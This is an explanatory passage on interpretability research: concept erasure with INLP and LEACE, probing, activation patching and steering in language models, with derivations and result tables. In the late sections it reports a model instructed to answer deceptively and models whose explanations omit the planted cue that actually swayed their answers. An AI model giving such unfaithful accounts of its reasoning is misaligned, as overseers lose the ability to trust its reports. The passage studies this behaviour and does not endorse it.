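As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels. To remove the dependency labels, INLP had deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in the hidden states, which clearly destroyed much other information.

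### When no linear classifier can beat a guess

Removing less requires knowing exactly when the linear information about a property is gone. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and five other researchers, shows that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean hidden state. They call this linear guardedness.

The proof has two halves. Take two classes, $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, and a linear classifier with the score $w^\top h + b$. Suppose first that both classes have the same mean, $\mu$. If the loss $L$ is convex, which the usual training losses are, then the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score:

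$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w^\top h + b,\, y)\,\big|\,y\big] \;\ge\; L\big(w^\top \mathbb{E}[h \mid y] + b,\, y\big) = L\big(w^\top \mu + b,\, y\big)$$

The right-hand side is the loss from giving every input the same score, $w^\top\mu + b$. So for any linear classifier, some constant score does at least as well.

Now suppose that the means, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, differ. Start from the best constant guess, which gives every input the probability $p$, the share of cases with $y = 1$. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the average loss with respect to $w$ at $w = 0$ is

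$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - y)\,h\big] = -\mathrm{Cov}(h, y) = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

If the mean hidden states of the two classes, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, differ, then moving a linear classifier's weights a small step from zero in the direction $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss, so the classifier beats a constant guess. The means are equal exactly when every entry of the hidden state has zero covariance with the label. The result also holds for more than two classes.

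"Beat" here refers to average loss, and a linear classifier can still have high accuracy. Suppose that one class lies at +1 nine times out of ten and at −9 otherwise, and the other class is its mirror image. Both have a mean of zero, but the sign alone identifies the class 90% of the time. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy would still output a constant. The guarantee therefore covers probes trained in the usual way, but not every possible linear classifier.

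### The smallest edit

Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit (a matrix plus a constant) that changes the hidden states least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the hidden states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the states so that every direction has the same variance. $P$ keeps only the directions that vary with the label, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result. For a two-valued label with covariance vector $c = \mathrm{Cov}(h, y)$, the formula becomes

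$$r(h) = h - c\;\frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}$$

Consider a hidden state with two entries, $x_1 = x_2 + y$ and $x_2$. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 equally often, and $x_2$ is independent of it, with mean 0 and variance 1. Only $x_1$ varies with the label, so

$$c = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

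The numerator is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $y$, and the denominator is 1. LEACE therefore subtracts $y$ from the first entry, turning $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_2, x_2)$. The mean squared change is the average of $y^2$, which is 1. A plain projection that deletes the first entry gives $(0, x_2)$, and its mean squared change is the average of $x_1^2$, which is 2. Both methods remove the label completely, but after LEACE, later layers can still read $x_2$ from the first entry.

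INLP would do worse than either. Its first probe would use $x_1 - x_2$, which predicts the label perfectly. Deleting that direction leaves both entries equal to $x_2 + y/2$, which still predicts the label. INLP would then have to delete the only remaining direction, which would also remove $x_2$.

To remove information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations, LEACE reduced the number of independent dimensions by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, and a probe could still predict the tags better than chance.

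### Running amnesic probing again

Belrose's team repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, erasing the tags from one layer at a time. When they used LEACE, erasing the tags from any layer before the eighth hardly changed the model's predictions, and erasing them from layer 11 hurt the predictions most. When they used INLP, layer 6 had the largest drop instead. The team attributes this difference to the hundreds of dimensions that INLP removes. They conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, although probes read it best from earlier layers.

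INLP doesn't always show the largest effect in layer 6, though. In the original study, where BERT could also see the words, Elazar and colleagues found the largest effect in layer 11, at 41 points after subtracting the damage from deleting an equal number of random directions at each layer. The random control in *LEACE* deleted only 18 directions, far fewer than INLP did, which may explain the disagreement. The layer with the largest effect also depends on the task. With masked words, Elazar and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 3 and in layer 12.

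In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the full procedure on three of the six properties. Mean projection uses a plain projection to remove the differences between class means. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT still got right.

| What they deleted | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
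|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| The property, with INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| The property, with mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| The property, with LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP, so those INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses these properties. LEACE and mean projection passed this control every time. Accuracy also recovered more after these two methods when the researchers restored the labels. For dependency labels, it recovered to 96.6% after LEACE and 87.1% after INLP.

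The rerun therefore still supports the original conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller. Erasing the 12 coarse tags with LEACE lowers performance by about 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study. The rerun covers one model, with a single run of each experiment, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise.

### Later layers can rebuild what one layer lost

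If erasing a property from one layer changes nothing, the model may not use the property, or later layers may have recovered it. Elazar and colleagues tested for recovery by training new probes on the layers after the deletion. When they deleted coarse part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, the probes lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Deletions in the later layers were harder to undo and lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

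*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a faster recovery in a model of astronomical data. The researchers used LEACE to erase a measure of how spread out an object is, but after the next attention step, a linear probe predicted that measure with an R² of 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the untouched model. LEACE had removed the linear form of the measure but not the information the model uses to recompute it. In a language model, such information might include nonlinear traces at the same position or the hidden states of other words.

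Because a layer can rebuild a property that was erased before it, Belrose's team erases the property at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the hidden states that enter the first layer, erase the property, run the layer, and then fit a new eraser to its output. This order lets each eraser remove what the previous layer rebuilt. INLP would not work here, because its damage would add up until the model produced gibberish.

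The researchers removed part-of-speech information from seven models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and about 4 million more to test the models. The table gives prediction error in bits per byte of text. SAL is an older method that uses a plain projection, and the last column gives the error of a predictor based only on token frequency.

| Model | Nothing erased | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
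|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose's team calls this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They add that using SAL alone would have exaggerated the effect. LEACE may exaggerate it too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predict text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should still use the rest of the context, so scrubbing must have broken something else as well.

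The random control is also too easy to beat. Hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, and a few random directions will mostly miss the important ones. A stricter control would give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang did, and remove those tags instead. If that did nearly as much damage as removing part of speech, the damage would come from losing information about which word is present rather than about its part of speech.

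### Equal means can hide nonlinear information

LEACE prevents only linear classifiers from recovering a concept. Suppose that examples of one class have the values −1 and +1 equally often, and examples of the other have −2 and +2 equally often. Both classes have a mean of zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but the distance from zero still identifies the class. Two neurons in an MLP are enough to compute that distance, one responding to positive values and the other to negative ones.

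In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), He, Li and colleagues measured how much a nonlinear probe can recover after erasure. They erased attributes such as smiling from the vectors that four image models produce for photographs of faces. On the data used to fit the eraser, linear probes scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, they scored 0.54 to 0.55, because class means estimated from a sample are not exact. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the new faces.

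These results come from image models, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for language models. They do show that a linear probe performing at chance is weak evidence that a concept is gone. Belrose's team doubts that any method can prevent every nonlinear model from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method that reduces some nonlinear probes to near chance, but the concept becomes harder to recover only as the method keeps fewer dimensions.

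In a causal experiment, a new probe's performance after the edit isn't quite the right test. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines a filter that shrinks certain directions without deleting them. Across three language models and seven properties, newly trained linear probes had the same average AUROC, 0.928, before and after the filter. The probes could compensate for the shrinkage by using larger weights. The model's own later layers have fixed weights, so shrinking a direction may change the model's output even when a new probe performs as well as before. A linear probe can also miss a property that the model uses. It fails to detect the property in the ±1 and ±2 classes, although the model's next MLP reads it perfectly.

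### Concepts that overlap

Erasing one concept can also damage another. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) works out the simplest case, two features whose directions have length 1 and dot product $\rho$. Projecting out one direction shrinks the other to length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the other direction keeps 60% of its length.

A more flexible linear edit can preserve the second feature completely, but it has to stretch other directions, and the stretching grows without limit as the two directions approach each other. Belrose's team had a similar problem when they used LEACE for concept scrubbing, because it can stretch hidden states. At certain layers of some models, the hidden states grew until the computation failed. The team solved this by mixing LEACE with a plain projection whenever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance.

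Correlated concepts are a subtler problem. In another test, Belrose's team erased gender from BERT's hidden states for short biographies, then had a classifier predict each person's profession from the erased states. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within a profession, the typical gap between the shares of women and men it classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the team retrained the classifier on the erased states.

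He and colleagues explain how this can happen. Let $Z$ be the erased attribute, such as gender, and let $T$ be a correlated label that is 0 or 1, such as whether someone is a nurse. Let $q$ be the share of cases with $T = 1$. Within each group, let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the covariances between the hidden state and $Z$, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ the mean hidden states, and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ the shares with $Z = 1$. Then

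$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

LEACE sets the left-hand side to zero. If $T$ and $Z$ are correlated and the two groups still have different means, the last term isn't zero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ can't both be zero. A linear probe can still find $Z$ among cases that share the same $T$. An eraser that removes $Z$ across the whole population must therefore either destroy the linear signal about $T$ or leave $Z$ readable within at least one group.

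In the main example, $T$ is a diagnosis of collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and $Z$ is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The diagnosis appeared on 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Erasing the tube lowered a linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet among images with the same diagnosis, the best classifier still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. For the face attributes, the corresponding AUROCs after LEACE were 0.860 to 0.900.

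Most of that remaining signal is nonlinear, since a linear probe scored 0.606 at detecting the tube. But as the equation predicts, some linear signal remained within each diagnosis, even when He and colleagues fitted and tested on the same images. Their variant of LEACE, which erases the tube separately within each diagnosis, raised the diagnosis probe's score back to 0.865 without making the tube noticeably easier to detect.

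The same algebra applies to amnesic probing of language models. If plural subjects tend to occur near other plural nouns, erasing the subject's number also removes some information about those nouns. A drop in accuracy might then come from losing either kind of information. Later layers that still have access to a nearby noun's number could also use it to recover part of what the eraser removed.

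Even if a concept is perfectly erased from a hidden state, it may be recoverable by combining that state with other information. Let $T$ and $Z$ be independent fair coin flips, and suppose the hidden state records only whether they match. The state alone carries no information about $Z$, but together with $T$, which is perhaps available from another position in the sentence, it determines $Z$ exactly.

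### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two scores for checking an intervention before drawing conclusions from it. Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. (This selectivity is unrelated to the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

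They tested several methods on subject–verb agreement in BERT, with sentences such as "The boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the nearest noun, "keys". Separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two numbers were independent, read both properties before and after each intervention. These are some of the scores for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

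| Method | What it does to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | reverses it | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | reverses it | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each hidden state to the opposite side of the boundary, much as Hao and Linzen did. It also disrupted BERT's choice of verb most consistently. Canby and colleagues conclude that removal may not be an effective test of what a model uses. They suggest that removal has low completeness because every English subject in these sentences is singular or plural, so a state with no number corresponds to no real input, and the validation probes were not trained on any such states.

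The low scores may say more about the measure than about removal. For a property with two values, Canby and colleagues score removal as

$$1 - 2\,\big|P(\text{plural}) - \tfrac12\big|$$

where $P(\text{plural})$ is the validation probe's output. Suppose that after removal the probe says "90% plural" for half the sentences and "90% singular" for the rest, with no relation to the truth. The hidden states then tell the probe nothing about the subject's number, but completeness is only 0.2. The formula penalises a confused probe for being confident. Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE, and a fair comparison would need a score based on whether the probe's answers are right.

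The ranking of methods isn't settled either. In the earlier version of the study, the nonlinear methods, including FGSM, were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and the linear method AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. In their December 2025 abstract, Canby and colleagues instead describe nonlinear interventions as "almost always more reliable". *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its new method reached perfect completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep and two nonlinear methods on nearly all the tests, but the comparison left out INLP and LEACE.

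Reversing a property is at least meant to produce a hidden state that a real sentence could produce, but pushing the state across a probe's boundary can still put it somewhere that no sentence would. Replacing the activation at one position with one from a real sentence with the opposite grammatical number avoids that problem at that position, although the rest of the model is still processing the original sentence.

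## Replacing or adding activations to test a probe's direction

Erasing a property from a model's activations can show that the output depended on it. A more demanding test is to change the property's value and check whether the output changes as expected for the new value. Researchers do this by copying activations from another input, or by adding a direction found by a probe. In such tests, some probes' directions have had the expected effect, while directions from equally accurate probes have barely affected the output. An edit can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the property, so these tests need controls too.

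### Moving discs inside Othello-GPT

The best-known success involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but almost all the moves the model predicted were legal.

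Nonlinear probes on the hidden states of Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, misclassified the state of a square only 1.7% of the time. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers altered its hidden states until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. Changing a disc's colour can change which moves are legal. For example, if an opponent's disc lies between an empty square and one of the player's own discs, the player may move to the empty square because this traps the opponent's disc. If the middle disc becomes the player's own, the move no longer traps anything in that row and is illegal unless it traps discs along another line.

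The unedited model's predictions contained 2.68 errors on average when measured against the edited board, and the edited model's contained 0.12. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the predictions weren't simply memorized from similar games. The researchers had to repeat each edit in the later layers, because those layers could otherwise recompute the original board from the moves.

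Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explain why linear probes read "mine or yours" so much better than "black or white". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. Let $m$ be +1 for that player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let $p$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

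$$c = m\,p$$

If $m$ and $p$ are independent and each is +1 half the time, $c$ has zero covariance with both of them. A linear probe that can read $m$ and $p$ perfectly can still only guess $c$, but a nonlinear probe can multiply them to get $c$. Adding or subtracting the directions for "mine" and "yours" was enough to change the model's moves.

Othello is an unusually good setting for this test because its rules determine the correct output after any edit. Ordinary language seldom has such rules. The English indefinite article comes close, because "a" goes before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound, whatever the spelling.

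Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, trained a linear probe on the input vectors of words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The probe classified all 41 exceptions correctly in Llama-3.2-3B, 39 of 41 in Qwen2.5-3B and 49 of 50 in Gemma-3-1b. After they removed the probe's direction, a new probe did no better than chance in cross-validation.

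To test whether the models used the direction, Kim and Lee made 500 artificial words by sampling vectors that resembled those of real words. In each vector, they varied only the component along the probe's direction, and asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence containing the word. All three models moved from preferring "a" to preferring "an" as the component went from its usual value for consonants to its usual value for vowels. The models had never seen these words, so they couldn't have memorised the right article for them.

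### Patching, subspace patching and steering

Three kinds of edit are common, and subject–verb agreement can illustrate all of them. The base sentence is "The key to the cabinet" and the source sentence is "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher runs the model on both, but edits one hidden state in the base run before the remaining layers run.

| Edit | New hidden state |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | $h_{\text{source}}$ |
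| Subspace patching | $h_{\text{base}} + BB^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$ |
| Steering | $h_{\text{base}} + \alpha d$ |

Activation patching copies the whole hidden state at "keys" into the position of "key". If the model then gives "are" a higher probability than "is", something in that state is sufficient to change the verb, given everything else in the base run. The state also encodes which word it belongs to, so the result doesn't show that grammatical number caused the change. In an early layer, the edit amounts to replacing the word itself. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) makes this point about patches that changed GPT-oss-20B's verdict on whether a piece of reasoning was valid. Early-layer patches often flipped the verdict, as expected. Patches in the layers where probes could read validity accurately often flipped it too, which is more informative.

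Subspace patching copies only the part of the source state that lies along chosen directions into the base state. These directions are the columns of $B$, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the only column is the probe's direction for number, patching gives the base state the source's value along that direction and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

Steering adds the "plural" direction $d$ with a chosen strength $\alpha$ and needs no source sentence. It too tests sufficiency, but a large $\alpha$ can push the state further than any real sentence would. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steers a model from one language to another and sets the scale by the average distance between the two languages along the axis. As a control, it adds random vectors of the same length.

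To test whether information along $d$ is necessary, researchers can remove that component, as in concept erasure, or patch in a state that lacks the information, and see whether the model stops giving the correct answer. Removing the information can give a different result from changing it. If the model has a second copy, removing the first may not affect the answer, although changing the first might still alter the verb.

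*SCIT* (2026) sets thresholds for sufficiency and necessity in models that reason through hidden states instead of written steps. A segment of stored activations counts as sufficient if swapping it in produces the source's answer at least 80% of the time and swapping in the main rival segment does so at most 25% of the time. A sufficient segment also counts as necessary if corrupting it lowers the success rate by at least 50 percentage points and corrupting inactive segments does much less damage. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but they define which results count as a failure.

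A patch also needs a control, since any foreign activation may disturb the output. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the hidden states at the positions of a model's written reasoning with states from a run without reasoning, then repeats the edit at an equal number of randomly chosen other positions. Only the disruption beyond what this control causes is evidence that the answer depended on the reasoning.

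### Equal accuracy, unequal effect

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared several ways of finding a direction for truth in Llama-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements classified new statements about as well as trained probes did. But when they added each direction to the model's hidden states, the mean difference was more effective than the probes' directions at making the model treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

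The two-entry example from concept erasure shows how this can happen. The hidden state is $(x_2 + y,\; x_2)$, where $y$ is +1 for true and −1 for false and $x_2$ is some unrelated property. The best linear probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. The mean difference is $(2,0)$. Take a false statement and push it until the probe reads "true":

$$(x_2 - 1,\; x_2) + (2,0) = (x_2 + 1,\; x_2)$$

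$$(x_2 - 1,\; x_2) + (1,-1) = (x_2,\; x_2 - 1)$$

The first result is the state that a true statement with the same $x_2$ would produce. The probe also classifies the second as true, but $x_2$ has fallen by 1. A probe's weights include corrections for unrelated variation, which help the probe classify a state but distort the state when the weights are added to it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes:

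$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for unrelated variation, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They compared all the directions at the same side effect, measured as the KL divergence in predictions on neutral text, so that a direction couldn't look better just by disturbing the model more.

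The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of directions that steered best was at least as close to the mean difference as the range that probed best. The mean difference did not always steer best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched.

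Equally accurate probes can also measure different things. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line proof. Let $T$ be a target property and $N$ a nuisance property, each 0 or 1, and compare the scores

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N \quad (0 < \alpha < 1)$$

Every case with $T = 1$ scores at least 1 on $s_2$, and every case with $T = 0$ scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore have a perfect AUROC, but only $s_2$ changes with $N$. Klein trained probes to detect opinions of the service in restaurant reviews, using data where these opinions usually matched opinions of the food. For probes statistically equivalent to the best one, reversing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54–83% of the gap between the classes in Qwen2.5-7B and by 25–63% in Gemma-2-9B. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect.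 Klein edited the text rather than the activations, so the experiment tests what the probes measure, not what the models use. If a probe responds to both opinions, adding its direction to a hidden state would be a poor test of either one.

These findings make failed steering experiments harder to interpret. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) probed Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first checkpoint, step 1,000, but steering along the same directions had no meaningful effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Xun concludes that models increasingly encode the variables but use them less and less. However, adding the probe's own direction is often a poor way to steer, so the choice of direction may explain part of this gap.

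Combining probes sometimes helps. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. Steering along the direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, scored above 0.65 in six of eight settings. The component that the probes share is presumably closer to the choice of instruction than any single probe is.

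Tests of directions for answer correctness have had mixed results. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), moving from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 questions, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the correctness direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found no comparable effect for correctness, but it used only 30 items per group, which gives a rate near 50% a standard error of about 9 points. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), whose evaluations were also small, tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including the mean difference and three trained adapters. Each changed the output, but not as intended.

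### Which of the probe's features move the answer?

A probe's direction may combine several features, only some of which affect the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. The probe still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

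They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's. The other measured how much a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both lists. The researchers then removed groups of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed:

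| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Features contributing most to the probe's actual score | 17.6% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction shifted the probe's reading by 0.16, compared with 0.05 for features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. It also removed more of the hidden state's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%), so the size of the edit doesn't explain the smaller effect on answers. Nearly all outputs were still valid answers, so the edits hadn't simply broken the model. The edits mainly pushed the model towards "False". In one sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way.

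The paper's title overstates these results. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the model. Selecting features with the probe alone also produced the most effective group of 16 features, once the selection accounted for how strongly each feature fires. The study shows that the angle between a feature and a probe is a poor guide to the feature's effect, but it tested only one layer of one model and is much weaker evidence against probes in general.

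A direction found for one concept can also contain another, as with logical validity and plausibility. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* found linear directions for validity and plausibility and showed that they largely align. Adding either direction biased the model's judgements of the other property. Judgements of validity depended more on content in models where the two directions aligned more closely.

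A change in the verdict doesn't show that an edit acted on validity alone. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) separated validity from believability by using syllogisms in which they varied independently. Removing the believability direction raised Qwen3's accuracy to 100%, whereas adding a validity direction didn't help. The improvement required reference examples from the same distribution as the test and a model that could already do the task. Llama-2 answered "no" to every syllogism, and no steering changed that.

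### Readable without control, needed without steering

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text and found two kinds of mismatch between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what controls its output. They computed a direction from the difference between average text and image representations, then removed it while the models worked on text-only tasks. In one task, the model must decide whether a written route leads back to its starting point. In a control task, it must give the value of a logical expression such as "not True and False".

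In BAGEL, a model with separate paths for understanding and generating images, a probe along the understanding path's direction was 73% accurate, clearly better than with random directions. Removing the direction didn't selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing up to 32 directions at once didn't either, because performance on control tasks fell at least as much. Removing the generation path's direction did have a selective effect, of 16.8 percentage points. The model may still use spatial information for understanding despite the null result. The understanding path's direction nearly coincides with the one along which hidden states vary most, so spatial information may be too entangled with everything else for a linear edit to isolate it.

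In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 points and raised it on the logic task by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had this kind of effect, even though the probe's direction accounts for only 0.14% of the hidden states' variance. Yet adding the same multiple of the direction to every token didn't reliably restore performance. The relevant information seems to lie in how the component along this direction varies from token to token, which adding a constant can't reproduce. A direction can therefore be necessary for a task even if steering with it fails.

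*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports roughly the opposite. It used function vectors, which are directions extracted from examples of a task. Adding one to a model's hidden states makes the model perform the task. Only three of the 72 combinations of task and model had an answer that the logit lens could decode but steering could not produce. It was more common for steering to succeed when the lens showed no sign of the answer at intermediate layers. This mismatch reflects a limit of the lens, and a trained probe might have found more.

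### When the edit works for the wrong reason

A successful edit can be as misleading as a failed one. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) studied questions about whether one object in a picture is above or below another. A probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B could read the answer 94% of the time, but the model itself answered barely better than chance. Editing hidden states along the decoded direction raised the model's accuracy from 58.5% to 79%. It also raised accuracy by 19.1 points when the picture was replaced with a blank grey image. That gain can't have come from helping the model use what it saw, because the blank image showed no objects.

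Random directions are too weak a control for errors like this. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether models' explanations of their answers draw on what actually caused them to give those answers. Each multiple-choice question began with a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models 64–68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, although their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. In the strongest case, a direction predicted the named option with an R² of 0.95, and intervening along it affected the explanation more than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry.

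Then Eftekharizadeh shuffled the labels and fitted another direction with the same procedure. This direction contained no information about which option the expert had named, but it reproduced 61–76% of the effect with edits of similar size. Most of the apparent success therefore came from the procedure finding influential directions regardless of the labels. This test serves as a control for interventions, as a control task does for probes. A result that fails it leaves open whether the model uses the cue, because the model could still do so through some other pathway.

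### An illusion in two dimensions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified a flaw that can affect subspace patching even when the edit has a large, specific effect. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $(u, v)$. The first tracks grammatical number, with $u = -1$ for singular and $u = 1$ for plural, but no later layer uses it. The second drives the output, but it is 0 for every real input.

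Now patch a singular base, $(-1, 0)$, from a plural source, $(1, 0)$, along the diagonal $d = (1,1)/\sqrt2$:

$$\tilde h = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \left[\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\cdot\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\right]\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The patch has activated $v$, so the output changes. If the base and source are exchanged, $v$ becomes −1 and the output moves the other way, so the diagonal seems to control number in both directions. But patching along $u$ alone would change nothing downstream, and patching along $v$ alone would have no effect because $v$ has the same value in the base and source. Patching along the diagonal converts the difference in $u$ into a change in $v$, which the model does not do without the patch.

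Large models have many directions in their activations that don't affect a layer's output. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues searched one such layer for a direction that controlled which of two names the model would produce. The direction they found had a strong effect, but the effect fell sharply when they patched only the part of it that affects the layer's output. A search for any direction that changes the model's output can evidently find one that relies on a part with no effect of its own.

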